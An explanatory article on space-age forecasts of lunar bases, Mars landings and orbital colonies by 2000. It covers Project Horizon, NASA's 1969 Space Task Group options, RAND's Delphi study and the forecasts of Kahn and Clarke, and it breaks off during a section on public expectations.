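# Space-age forecasts of lunar bases and orbital colonies by 2000, and why they failed

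## What had human spaceflight achieved by 1972, and what existed in 2000?

Between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, government planners, engineers, expert panels and much of the public expected people to be living and working well beyond the Earth by 2000. They expected lunar bases, landings on Mars, towns in orbit and scheduled passenger flights into space. None of this had happened by 2000. Human spaceflight had continued, but only on a small scale and close to the Earth.

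The forecasters based their expectations on the progress they had just lived through, which has few equals in the history of engineering.

### From Sputnik to the last Moon landing

- 4 October 1957: the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It carried nobody.
- 12 April 1961: the Soviet pilot Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. NASA, the American space agency, gives his flight time as 1 hour 48 minutes in its table of *U.S. and Russian Human Space Flights*.
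- 18 March 1965: Alexei Leonov climbed out of his Soviet capsule on a tether and made the first spacewalk.
- 15 December 1965: two American Gemini capsules met in orbit, the first true rendezvous. They came within about 30 centimetres of each other and stayed close for five hours, according to Rumerman, Gamble and Okolski (2007), in *U.S. Human Spaceflight*.
- 24 December 1968: Apollo 8 carried three Americans into orbit around the Moon. They were the first people to leave the neighbourhood of the Earth.
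- 20 July 1969: Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon in Apollo 11.
- December 1972: Apollo 17 made the sixth landing, and the last.

People first walked on the Moon less than twelve years after the launch of the first satellite. When President Kennedy set the goal of a landing, on 25 May 1961, the United States had only fifteen minutes of experience in human spaceflight, all from Alan Shepard's suborbital flight three weeks earlier. The Moon plan depended on the kind of rendezvous carried out in 1965, because the landing craft had to take off from the surface and meet its mother ship in lunar orbit.

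The landings also improved quickly. Armstrong and Aldrin walked on the surface for two and a half hours. Rumerman and colleagues record that the Apollo 17 moonwalks totalled 22 hours, and that the two astronauts stayed for three days in a valley and had a rover to drive. That was the last landing, because NASA had already cancelled Apollo 18, 19 and 20 in 1970 for lack of money.

### The year 2000

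Nobody was in space at the start of 2000. The Space Shuttle Discovery had landed on 27 December 1999 after repairing the Hubble Space Telescope, and the Russian space station Mir had been empty since August. Seven crewed flights launched that year.

| Flight | Time in space in 2000 | People | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle Endeavour | 11–22 February | 6 | Mapping the Earth by radar |
| Soyuz TM-30 | 4 April–16 June | 2 | Last crewed stay on Mir |
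| Shuttle Atlantis | 19–29 May | 7 | Supplies and repairs for the International Space Station |
| Shuttle Atlantis | 8–20 September | 7 | Preparing the station for its first residents |
| Shuttle Discovery | 11–24 October | 7 | Station assembly |
| Soyuz TM-31 | From 31 October | 3 | First resident crew of the station |
| Shuttle Endeavour | 1–11 December | 5 | Fitting the station's large solar panels |

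In all, 37 people were in space at some point that year. The average number there at any time was just under two, and on more than half the days there was no one. The most at once was nine, for ten days in May, when seven astronauts were working on the new station and two cosmonauts were aboard the old one.

The two cosmonauts on Mir were Sergei Zalyotin and Alexander Kaleri. Their flight lasted 72 days and 19 hours, and NASA's *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* for fiscal year 2000 lists it as the final Soyuz mission to the station. Nobody lived on Mir again, and Russia brought it down into the Pacific in March 2001.

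Most of its successor, the International Space Station, was still on the ground. Zvezda, the Russian module with the living quarters and life support, had been due in orbit in 1998 but was not launched until July 2000. The first residents, the American William Shepherd and the Russians Yuri Gidzenko and Sergei Krikalev, arrived on 2 November and were the only people in space at the end of the year. They stayed until 19 March 2001, according to The Space Devs' *Expedition 1*, an entry in an open spaceflight database.

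By the end of 2000, nobody had flown in space at their own expense. A Tokyo broadcaster had paid for its reporter Toyohiro Akiyama to visit Mir in December 1990, and a private company, MirCorp, put up money for the last stay on Mir, hoping to turn the station into a business. The first person to buy his own seat, the American investor Dennis Tito, flew in April 2001.

collectSPACE's *L+500 and counting* (2009) lists space travellers in the order of their first flights, counting anyone who passed an altitude of 100 kilometres. It lists 60 people up to Apollo 17 and 398 up to the end of 2000. All but one of the 398, the rocket-plane pilot Joseph Walker, reached orbit. The number of newcomers rose from about five a year before the end of Apollo to about twelve a year afterwards. But all 397 who reached orbit had travelled in vehicles belonging to the American or Soviet (later Russian) government,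 and none had gone beyond low Earth orbit after 1972.

No human left low Earth orbit between the return of Apollo 17 in December 1972 and the end of 2000. In the summer of 2000 NASA published a strategic plan that described how people might go farther, which it said it had not done in many years. The gap lasted another quarter of a century, until Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts on a ten-day loop around the Moon (Drake, 2026, *NASA’s Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission*). They passed behind the Moon on 6 April and were due to splash down on 10 April (NASA, 2026). They did not land on the Moon, but NASA hoped to attempt a landing as early as 2028 (Cutmore, 2026, *Artemis II in pictures*).

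### Orbits, payloads and prices

Low Earth orbit is the region a few hundred kilometres up where space stations fly. A spacecraft stays there by moving sideways at nearly eight kilometres a second, fast enough that its fall keeps curving around the planet. During its last crewed stay, Mir orbited at roughly 370 kilometres, circling the Earth every 92 minutes. The Moon is about a thousand times farther away. Most missions beyond low Earth orbit stop there first, so their cost depends heavily on the cost of reaching it.

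A rocket's payload is what it delivers, such as a satellite, a capsule with its crew, or a load of water and spare parts. Nearly all of the weight at liftoff is the rocket's own structure and propellant. The Shuttle weighed about 2,000 tonnes at liftoff, and NASA lists its maximum payload to a low orbit as 24.9 tonnes, a little over one per cent. The farther the destination, the less a rocket can carry. The Delta II, a medium-sized American rocket of the same period, could lift 5,089 kilograms to low Earth orbit, but only 1,842 kilograms onto the path towards the much higher orbit that communications satellites use. Delivering a tonne to the Moon therefore costs far more than delivering a tonne to low Earth orbit.

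Launch cost per kilogram is the cost of a launch divided by the payload it puts in low Earth orbit. If a launch costs $100 million and delivers 5,000 kilograms, the cost is $20,000 per kilogram. This figure applies to a full load; the same rocket carrying half as much costs twice as much per kilogram. Comparing prices from different years also requires adjusting for inflation. By the inflation factors that NASA uses for its budget history, one dollar of 1969 equals four dollars of 1999, so comparing an Apollo-era price with a modern one without this adjustment understates the Apollo-era price by a factor of four.

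Most rockets of the period were expendable: each flew once. A Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo to the Moon, stood 110 metres high and weighed more than 2.7 million kilograms with its fuel. Only the small cone carrying the three astronauts returned to Earth. A reusable launcher flies again, like an aircraft, so the cost of building it can be spread over many flights. Whether reuse saves money depends on how much work the vehicle needs between flights and how often it flies. The Space Shuttle became a major test of this.

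Enthusiasts have used the words "visit", "base" and "settlement" loosely. Here, a visit is a trip on which the crew bring everything they need and then leave, as in all six Apollo landings. A base is a lasting installation where crews take turns and live on supplies from home, as scientists do in Antarctica, and they have to leave if the supplies stop. By the end of 2000, the International Space Station was a very small base in low Earth orbit. A settlement is a place where people live permanently, raise children and produce most of what they use, so they might manage if supply ships stopped coming.

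Apollo showed that people could visit the Moon, but a base is a much larger undertaking, and a settlement is much larger still. A base needs deliveries for as long as it operates, so someone has to keep paying for them after the publicity from the first landing has faded. A settlement needs farms, repair shops and industry, and nobody had tried to run any of these beyond Earth by 2000.

### Plans, conditional forecasts and unconditional forecasts

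The space-age statements that people now tend to group together as failed predictions were of quite different kinds.

A plan sets out what an agency would do if somebody paid for it. In September 1969, the Space Task Group, a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew, produced a plan for a programme to follow Apollo. A conditional forecast is a claim about what could be done given money, a better engine or enough customers, while an unconditional forecast is a claim about what will happen.

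*Man in Space* (Froehlich, 1971), a booklet NASA published in January 1971, contains funded plans, speculation and firm predictions, sometimes on the same page. It describes Skylab, the first American space station, as a funded project to be launched in late 1972 and house one crew for 28 days, then two more for eight weeks each. NASA launched it in 1973, only a few months late. The booklet mostly uses "may" and "might" when describing a larger "space base" for a hundred or more people, with restaurants, a nuclear reactor and spin to imitate gravity. It is more definite about cost, predicting that reusable vehicles "will lower the cost of space travel to one-tenth" of what it was with expendable ones.

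It is easy to miss where the pictures move from planned programs to proposed ones. The caption under a painting of a lunar base, which no one had agreed to pay for, states that it "will permit extensive exploration of the Moon". The explanation that the pictures show "planned and proposed programs" appears only at the front. But Froehlich was cautious in some places where others were not. He expected scientists, physicians and technicians to ride the Shuttle, but thought seats would remain too scarce for the general public.

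Plans, conditional forecasts and unconditional forecasts fail in different ways. If nobody funds a plan, the planners have not made a false prediction, although they may have badly misjudged the cost or duration of the work. A conditional forecast is untested until its condition is met, so the absence of a Moon base in 2000 does not refute the claim that a well-funded NASA could have built one. Only an unconditional forecast with a date is proved false when the date passes without the predicted event. Robert Truax, an American rocket pioneer, predicted in 1980 that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000. Writing in Natural History in 2006, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson compared that figure with the actual number, which was three.

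In practice the line is less clear, since a forecaster who writes "will" has often assumed, without saying so, that funding will continue. That assumption is itself a forecast about budgets and voters. Tyson thought the enthusiasts got it wrong because they understood the machines but misunderstood why anyone paid for them.

He may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Perhaps the obstacle was physical, and no rocket or habitat that people knew how to build could have kept them alive and supplied in space in any numbers. Perhaps the engineering was sound but the obstacle was economic, and nothing people could do in space was worth the cost of sending them. Or perhaps it was political, and rich countries could have afforded at least the lunar base, but their governments chose to spend the money on something else. These explanations are hard to separate, since physics sets a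 minimum cost and governments decide whether to pay it. They also may not matter equally for a dozen people on the Moon and a town in orbit.

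## What did NASA and the US military plan to build after the first Moon landings?

The US Army had designed a Moon base by June 1959, almost two years before anyone flew in space. NASA's plans were most ambitious ten years later, in the weeks around Apollo 11. Nearly all the documents from this period are plans, and most say that the dates depended on money.

### Military bases on the Moon

In March 1959 Lieutenant General Arthur Trudeau, the Army's head of research, ordered Project Horizon, a study of a lunar outpost. He feared that the Soviet Union would build one first and claim the ground around it. He also thought the Moon might be useful for watching the Earth, relaying messages and perhaps basing weapons. Engineers at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency, where Wernher von Braun's rocket team worked, led the study and finished it in under three months. The U.S. Army's *Summary and Supporting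 Considerations* (1959), the first volume of the report, proposed landing two men in April 1965 and having twelve living in a permanent outpost by November 1966.

The engineers planned for the base's crew to live in metal tanks about three metres across and six metres long, buried in lunar soil. The soil would protect the crew from radiation and meteoroids and keep the tanks' surroundings at a steady −40 °C. Each tank would have double walls, with the gap between them open to the lunar vacuum to insulate it like a thermos flask. The engineers calculated that heat from the lights would be nearly enough to keep the rooms comfortable. Nuclear reactors set in pits would supply power.

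Getting there was harder, because a rocket that could carry two men straight to the Moon with the means to return needed 12 million pounds of thrust at liftoff, and the planners knew that the country would not have one in time. They planned instead to use a rocket with 2 million pounds of thrust. One launch would put the Moon ship into low Earth orbit, further launches would bring propellant, and a crew of about ten living in orbit would fuel the ship. A ship fuelled this way could land almost 22 tonnes on the Moon, compared with less than 3 tonnes for a direct flight.

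The schedule required 229 launches by the end of 1967, to deliver 343 tonnes of cargo and 42 people to the Moon. The Army put the cost of the whole programme at $6 billion over eight and a half years. Even if all of that went on launches, it would come to only about $26 million each. The planners were counting on recovering and reusing the first stages, which nobody had yet done, so that 73 boosters would be enough for all 229 launches. Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion and put twelve men on the Moon, for at most three days each.

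The planners wrote most of the Horizon report in the future tense, stating that the first landing "will be made in April 1965". In the conclusions, they asked for an early decision and "adequate funding", and described their schedule as the earliest the country could manage. Horizon was therefore a plan whose forecast depended on conditions that nobody met. Von Braun's team moved to NASA in 1960. Apollo later showed that the engineers had been roughly right about what people could build but far too hopeful about the price. They were still more cautious than their successors about future prices, since they expected no tenfold fall in the foreseeable future and saw no reason to wait for one.

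The Air Force completed a rival plan, Lunex, in May 1961, the same month Kennedy set the goal of a landing. Its planners wanted a first landing in 1967 and an underground base for 21 airmen in 1968, for $7.5 billion. They preferred a direct flight, which the Army had ruled out, so they needed a huge new rocket. Lunex was also a bid for money, but it failed when Kennedy gave the Moon program to NASA, a civilian agency with orders only for a landing.

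### Apollo Applications

In 1964 President Johnson asked NASA which missions should follow those approved for the 1960s, and NASA replied with its *Summary Report, Future Programs Task Group* (1965). Later in 1965 the agency set up a programme called Apollo Applications, which would use Apollo's rockets and capsules for long stays in Earth orbit and longer expeditions on the Moon. An early schedule, from March 1966, had 45 launches, 19 of them using the giant Saturn V rocket.

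By early 1969, the approved part of these plans had shrunk to a single orbital workshop and three crews to visit it, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*, an article on the agency's post-Apollo planning. The workshop was the upper stage of a Saturn rocket, fitted out as a laboratory and living quarters, and NASA renamed it Skylab in 1970. Three crews lived there in 1973 and 1974, the last for 84 days.

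Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, NASA's rocket centre in Alabama, still hoped for a second Skylab. *Space Flight Evolution* (von Tiesenhausen and Sharpe, 1970) described a station made from the backup hardware that would last up to two years, with crews staying for four to six months. NASA built the backup workshop, but it never flew and is now in a museum in Washington.

Even a funded plan could slip. In February 1969 NASA expected to launch the Skylab workshop in late 1971, but it went up about a year and a half later. The more ambitious schedules of 1969 were unfunded and made no allowance for such delays.

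### NASA thinks bigger

NASA's plans of 1969 were more ambitious than those of the year before. In 1968 Homer Newell, a senior NASA official, set up twelve working groups to plan the agency's future. Newell himself called the result "pedestrian, even timid" (Heppenheimer 1999, *The Space Shuttle Decision*). Thomas Paine, who had joined NASA that January from a General Electric think tank, became head of the agency in October and wanted his staff to be bolder.

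At a meeting that Paine chaired on 27 January 1969, officials broadly agreed on a 12-person station in Earth orbit by 1975, followed by an outpost for as many as 100. By June they had added a lunar base by 1976, a space shuttle by 1977 and preparations for a flight to Mars as early as the 1980s. This order is odd, because the shuttle was supposed to make everything else affordable but came after both the station and the Moon base. Perhaps nobody had yet reconciled the dates. Three months later, even the version of the plan with no limit on money scheduled the lunar base for 1978, three years after the shuttle.

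Nixon had already received more cautious advice. The Task Force on Space (1969), a panel of scientists and engineers under the physicist Charles Townes, reported on 8 January, shortly before Nixon took office. Most of its members wanted human spaceflight to continue, with about $4 billion a year for NASA as a whole. They opposed any immediate commitment to a large space station and advised against a goal such as a Mars landing before 1985, "even though such a goal might be achievable".

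One member, Francis Clauser, thought the report too gloomy. He wrote to Townes that the United States could put people on Mars before 1980, because human ingenuity would carry the country upward "at an ever-accelerating rate", but he left the decision to Nixon and the public. His colleagues doubted that a Mars landing was worth committing to, though they had not called it impossible.

### How the parts fitted together

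NASA wanted to build a few machines and use each for several jobs. The Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) describes the main parts as follows.

- **Station module:** permanent quarters for 6 to 12 people, first in low Earth orbit and later in other orbits.
- **Space base:** several station modules joined together, to hold 50 to 100 people and serve as a large laboratory.
- **Lunar orbit station:** the same module again, circling the Moon, from which crews would go down to the surface.
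- **Shuttle:** a reusable launcher that carried people, supplies and fuel to low Earth orbit "in an airline-type mode".
- **Space tug:** a smaller reusable rocket for moving people and equipment between orbits. It would also serve as the lander at the Moon.
- **Nuclear stage:** a reusable rocket for the long haul between low Earth orbit and lunar orbit. A reactor would heat hydrogen and expel it as exhaust. Engineers had been testing such reactors in Nevada, and Heppenheimer records that they expected a flight engine soon after 1975.
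- **Surface base:** the lunar outpost itself, which would follow the orbiting station.
- **Mars ship:** a station module for living quarters, with nuclear stages to push it and a separate craft for the landing.

A traveller to the lunar base would take the shuttle to the station, a nuclear stage to lunar orbit and a tug down to the surface. Food, air, equipment and fuel would go the same way, and the fuel would take up much of the capacity.

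In June 1970 E. M. Grenning, an engineer at NASA's planning contractor Bellcomm, counted the flights that a slightly slowed version of the most ambitious option would need. A nuclear stage would carry six people and about 41 tonnes of cargo to lunar orbit, and it would take six shuttle flights to fill its tanks. A tug would then burn about 23 tonnes of propellant flying to the surface and back, so a single landing could use up more than half of that cargo. Grenning's total for 1975 to 1984 was 518 shuttle flights, with the rate reaching 90 a year, or one every four days, by mid-1980. Expeditions to Mars would have added more flights.

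Every part of this system relied on the shuttle. If the shuttle cost too much to fly, or was grounded for a year after an accident, the nuclear stages would have no fuel and the people on the Moon would have no supplies. The Task Force on Space had thought launch costs could fall substantially, but only if the number of flights rose, and it had not recommended starting on an expensive new launcher to achieve this.

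### Von Braun's expedition to Mars

After the success of Apollo 11, NASA gave Mars top priority in its proposals. On 4 August 1969 Paine sent von Braun, by then director of the Marshall center, to present a Mars expedition to the Space Task Group in half an hour.

Von Braun proposed sending two six-person ships from Earth orbit in November 1981. Each ship would have three nuclear stages side by side. The outer two would fire first to send the rest of the ship towards Mars, then separate, turn round and brake back into Earth orbit for reuse. The middle stage would stay with the crew, slow the ship into orbit around Mars and later send it home. The two ships would travel together so that either could bring back all twelve people if the other failed. They would reach Mars in August 1982, spend about eighty days there and return by way of Venus, arriving at Earth in August 1983.

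At the time, the longest human spaceflight had lasted fourteen days. The Space Task Group acknowledged that it still needed a detailed study of the physical and mental effects of flights lasting 500 to 600 days. It also wanted life-support systems and power supplies reliable enough for such a voyage.

Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force and a member of the group, brought a letter of dissent to the same meeting. He had been NASA's deputy administrator until the previous year. Seamans opposed committing to Mars, and did not yet want to commit to a large space station. He supported research on a launcher that would cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of ten or more, but thought it "not yet clear that we have the technology".

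Von Braun's date of 1981 was the earliest an expedition could leave if the country decided to pay for one, but he did not expect the country to pay. He had watched support for large projects decline during the 1960s, and he doubted that another programme as large as Apollo would follow, let alone a larger one. His presentation is therefore much better evidence of what NASA's engineers thought they could do than of what he thought would happen.

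### The Space Task Group's options

The group delivered its report to Nixon on 15 September 1969. It compared programmes at several levels of spending, from one with unlimited funding to one without astronauts. The table shows annual NASA spending in 1969 dollars; NASA was then spending about $4 billion a year.

| | Maximum pace | Option I | Options II and III | Low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | None |
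| Shuttle | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | None |
| Space tug | 1976 | 1978 | 1981 | None |
| Nuclear stage | 1978 | 1978 | 1981 | None |
| Lunar orbit station | 1976 | 1978 | Later than Option I | None |
| Lunar surface base | 1978 | 1980 | Later than Option I | None |
| 50-person space base | 1980 | 1980 | Later than Option I | None |
| 100-person space base | 1985 | 1985 | Later than Option I | None |
| First Mars expedition | 1981 | 1983 | 1986 in II; no date in III | None |
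| Spending | Limited only by technology | $8–10 billion in 1980 | Peak of $5.7 billion in 1976; in II, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | Falls to $2–3 billion |

The group rejected the maximum pace because the money required would grow faster than any budget it could foresee. It kept the column to show what technology alone would allow. Unlimited money would have brought the lunar base and the Mars expedition forward by only two years each compared with Option I, and the space base not at all. The planners evidently thought that $8–10 billion a year would buy almost everything the engineers could deliver.

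Options II and III differed only in their plans for Mars. Both kept spending near $4 billion a year for two years, then raised it so that NASA could develop the station and the shuttle at the same time. Developing them one after the other would have kept the budget to $4–5 billion a year but taken longer.

The low level, which was as much a threat as an option, kept a strong programme of robotic spacecraft but suspended human flight after the Apollo and Apollo Applications missions. The group argued that only this would save a lot of money, since even a very small human programme would need its factories, launch crews and control rooms, and would become less safe as skilled people sat idle. Agnew and Paine urged Nixon to choose Option II. Paine (1969) wrote to him on 19 September, reporting "positive and widespread public support" for the group's work.

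Some of the dates are less firm than the table suggests. For Option I, the text puts the Mars launch in the "mid-1980's", while the table gives 1983. The recommendations at the front of the report ask only for a Mars landing before the end of the century. White House staff had insisted on changes to the recommendations in the last days of drafting, so that Nixon would not appear to be choosing only among ambitious options.

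### Was the report a forecast?

The group's schedule was mostly conditional on government approval. The group stated that the schedule and its costs were "subject to Presidential choice and decision", and it described the 1981 Mars mission as possible "if the Nation were to accept this commitment". It also gave dates by which the government had to decide on each milestone. Under Option I, the government had to approve the station, the shuttle and the tug in fiscal year 1971, but could wait until fiscal 1974 to approve the Mars lander. Under Options II and III, it had until about fiscal 1972 to approve the station and the shuttle.

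These decision dates make the report easier to judge than most predictions about the year 2000. By mid-1972 Nixon had approved only the shuttle, so readers could already see that the schedules had lapsed.

The report did contain some real predictions. The group concluded that NASA had the organisation and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years, a conditional forecast that remains untested. It also predicted how much money would be available, offering its three numbered options as programmes at budget levels that "appear possible during the next decade". This judgement about what presidents and Congress would pay for was wrong almost at once. NASA asked for about $4.5 billion for fiscal 1971, and the President approved $3.33 billion.

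The cost estimates were also open to doubt. The group expected the shuttle and the station each to need about $1 billion a year at their peaks. Robert Mayo, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, had attended its meetings as an observer. Ten days after the report reached Nixon, Mayo told him that its figures seemed "significantly underestimated", even before inflation. Mayo had reason to be suspicious because he was trying to hold spending down, but if he was right, Option II would have cost more than the report stated even under a president who supported it.

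### The dates disappear

By the following summer NASA had stopped putting dates on most of the plan. In *A Space Station Overview*, a briefing to European space officials in Paris, Mathews (1970) presented the same sequence of permanent bases, first in Earth orbit and then farther out, connected by reusable vehicles. He called the plan flexible and gave no schedule for its longer-term parts. Von Tiesenhausen and Sharpe also gave an order of events but no timetable, though one of their charts shows a Mars landing mission for 1986, the date in Option II. In their preface they warned that, apart from the first Skylab, the missions "are not approved but are in various study phases".

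In 1971 North American Rockwell, which had built the Apollo command module, finished its Lunar Base Synthesis Study for NASA. The company's engineers designed a base for twelve people, using modules adapted from the planned space station and tugs to carry crews and supplies down from lunar orbit. The design depended on station modules and tugs that NASA never built.

Specialists who read these documents could see how much remained unfunded. The public was more likely to learn about the plan from a booklet such as Froehlich's, part of a series that NASA introduced as presenting "the planned programs of NASA for the coming decade". Its chapter on the shuttle, which Nixon would not approve for another year, is titled "Spaceliner of Tomorrow", and the one on the station and the space base "A City in Orbit".

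## What did expert forecasters and the public expect, and how did they score?

NASA's 1969 schedules set out what the agency would do if a president funded the plans. Many people who tried to predict what would actually happen arrived at similar dates. One of the earliest and most careful attempts came from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In 1963 and 1964, its researchers asked panels of experts when they expected a long list of inventions and events, including a Moon base and a landing on Mars.

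### The RAND study

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a study that used the Delphi method, a technique developed at RAND that polls experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. The panelists never met, so nobody could sway the others through seniority or eloquence. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. The researchers approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 12 economists, nine social scientists and five writers. The science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part, as did William Pickering, who ran the laboratory that built NASA's planetary probes.

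Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned 14 or 15 forms per round on average. The first questionnaire asked what developments the experts foresaw, and the second asked when each would happen. The organisers worked out the year by which each expert gave an event an even chance of happening. They then reported the median of these years and the quartiles, which mark the range of the middle half of the answers. In the later rounds, experts who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, which the whole panel could read before answering again.

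The space panel returned 18, 10, 15 and 18 questionnaires in the four rounds. Judging by the attendance figures, 29 people took part at some point, but only six answered all four questionnaires and 13 answered just one. The dates below therefore come from a small group whose membership kept changing.

### The space panel's timetable

The panel expected that by 1984 a permanent lunar base would house ten people indefinitely and crews would have flown past Mars and Venus. It expected that by 2000 people would have landed on Mars and would be making rocket propellant on the Moon, and that commercial rockets would be carrying traffic between places on Earth.

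Gordon and Helmer's chart of the results lists 48 developments in order of their median dates, and their text gives exact dates for some of them. For the others, the ranges in the second column of the table are rough estimates of when the panel expected them, based on their positions in the chart.

| Development | Median date | Quartiles | What had happened by the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Achieved in 1969 |
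| First landing on the Moon | 1968–1970 | | Achieved in 1969 |
| Crewed inspection of satellites | 1970 | 1970–1974 | Shuttle astronauts repaired a satellite in 1984 |
| Ten-person scientific station | 1970–1984 | | Several stations, all with smaller resident crews |
| Reusable launcher | 1970–1984 | | The Shuttle, partly reusable, from 1981 |
| Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | 1970–1984 | | None |
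| Permanent lunar base | 1970–1984 | | None |
| People landing on Mars | 1984–1990 | | None |
| Uncrewed probe leaving the solar system | 1984–1990 | | Pioneer 10 passed the orbit of Neptune in 1983 |
| Propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | None |
| Commercial rocket transport across the Earth | 2000 | 1985–never | None |

The panel did very well up to 1970. Gordon and Helmer noticed that its members agreed closely about events in the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that space specialists expected to keep. NASA already had a deadline and a budget for the Moon landing, so predicting it mostly meant trusting a programme that was under way. The panel had much less to go on when it gave dates for a lunar base and a Mars ship, because nobody had funded either.

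The panel also got the order of events wrong. It expected people to have landed on Mars by the time an uncrewed probe left the solar system. Pioneer 10 was beyond all the planets by 1983, but nobody has yet been to Mars.

The final questionnaire asked experts for the years by which each event would have a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of occurring. The experts had to consider whether anyone would pay for these events, so their answers are closer to unconditional forecasts than NASA's plans were. In the panels that gave both dates, the 90 per cent date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent date. If the lunar base fitted this pattern, an expert who gave it an even chance by 1984 would have given it a 90 per cent chance by about 2000.

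### Who agreed, and who did not

Most people who knew of the study had heard of it second-hand. Time's *The Futurists* (1966), an essay on the new profession of forecasting, reported that 82 scientists had "agreed" that there would be a permanent lunar base long before 2000 and that people would have landed on Mars. The number was wrong, because the 82 came from all six panels, including the economists and novelists, and only 18 people returned the space panel's last questionnaire. Those 18 had not agreed on the dates either, since the dates were medians and about half the panel expected each event later.

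Some panel members doubted the more ambitious items altogether. A minority thought that nobody would make propellant on the Moon for at least fifty years, if ever, because carrying the machinery there would be prohibitively expensive. Others made the same objection to manufacturing breathable atmospheres on the Moon or planets. Some also objected that research stations on the nearer planets and a permanent Mars base would be extremely difficult to supply.

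The whole panel saw these objections before it gave its final answers. Its median date for lunar propellant was still 1990, although a quarter of the members put it later than 2020. Gordon and Helmer said the panel disagreed about when this would happen, "but not whether", leaving out the minority's "if ever". They later conceded that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons and let the others criticise those reasons, even if that took an extra round. The objection about transport costs appears only in a questionnaire reprinted at the back of the report.

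The automation panel expected that by 1990 a machine would be able to take a standard IQ test, with questions printed in English, and score above 150. In the first estimates the upper quartile was "never". The organisers then clarified the question and asked again, and the median was 1995 with an upper quartile of 2025. After the last round, the median was 1990 and the upper quartile was 2000. No machine could do this in 2000. The space panel's median for lunar propellant was also 1990, but the automation panel agreed much more closely on the date.

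When the organisers asked a space question more than once, the experts' answers moved closer together, and the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to 63 per cent of its original width. But people can converge on a wrong date, and Gordon and Helmer accepted that showing experts the group's answers put mild social pressure on them.

Bauman (2020) looks back at the study for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* She counts artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the successes and the population forecast among the failures. She mentions outposts in space as one of the topics but does not score them.

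### Herman Kahn and the Hudson Institute

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 to do similar research. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became the best-known work of professional forecasting. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Most concern life on Earth. The space items include direct broadcasts from satellites to homes, artificial moons to light large areas at night, permanent crewed satellites and lunar installations, and interplanetary travel.

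A second list has 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener thought less likely, including substantial bases on the Moon or planets and the widespread use of rockets for commercial or private transport. They were therefore more cautious than RAND's space panel about large bases, although they still expected a permanent foothold on the Moon.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their main list of 100 items, according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. They described the 25 less likely items as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. Muehlhauser therefore reasons that they must have given each item on the main list a probability above 83 per cent. The book disclaims any attempt to predict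 particular aspects of the future, but Muehlhauser finds this unconvincing because hundreds of its statements read naturally as predictions. It is also hard to read "very likely", the book's label for the main list, as anything other than a prediction.

Ten years later the Hudson Institute produced a study of space development for NASA. *Long-Term Prospects for Developments in Space* (Brown and Kahn, 1977) describes four scenarios in detail, as told by a historian looking back from about 2077. In the optimistic one, a lunar programme and the first space tourists arrive before 2000. Brown and Kahn considered one of the four the most reasonable and treated the others as extremes. They also summarised eight shorter scenarios, from "Tragic" and "Bleak" to "Utopian Far-Out". In the one they called "Conservative", space activity continues on a constrained, business-as-usual basis for several decades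 because hard economic calculation justifies little more.

That is a fair description of the next quarter of a century. But such a wide range of scenarios was almost bound to include something close to the truth, so Brown and Kahn deserve only limited credit. They also hoped their scenarios would raise interest in NASA, which they thought was low partly because the public did not understand how exciting space development could be between 1985 and 2000. Their list of reasons for writing scenarios includes "ammunition for bureaucratic and political action".

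They also thanked Clarke and Gerard O'Neill, the physicist then promoting orbital colonies, and took much of their technical information from NASA's own studies. Clarke had answered RAND's questionnaires too. Several forecasts thus agreed partly because the same few people had contributed to them, and counting each one as a separate opinion would overestimate the support for a lunar base.

### Clarke's dates and Kubrick's film

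Clarke put dates on his forecasts more readily than most. A chart in his *Profiles of the Future* (1962) has people landing on the planets by about 1980 and colonising them by about 2000. He was also a serious student of rocketry, and some of his other forecasts were very good. Karnofsky quotes several in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. In 1950 Clarke thought it fairly certain that the first spacecraft to survey the planets would be uncrewed and would not try to land. In 1964 he described a world in which satellites let people call friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, and run a business from Tahiti as easily as from London.

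Some of his forecasts about machines failed too. In 1949 he expected robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. By then only NASA's two Viking landers had done much work on the surface.

In 1968 Clarke's ideas reached a far larger audience through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film he wrote with its director, Stanley Kubrick. It shows a large space station, a winged shuttle, a base on the Moon and a crewed voyage to Jupiter. According to an essay published by Project Syndicate, NASA had adopted most of these steps in its long-range plan in 1959, and government support for them inspired Kubrick. The film was therefore close to official thinking, apart from that voyage and what the astronauts found at Jupiter. It showed the audience what NASA hoped to build and put a year on it, although it was a story rather than a forecast and Kubrick did not need to believe in the date.

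### What the public saw and expected

The shuttle in the film had Pan American airline markings, and the station had a Hilton hotel. Both companies had encouraged the idea in real life.

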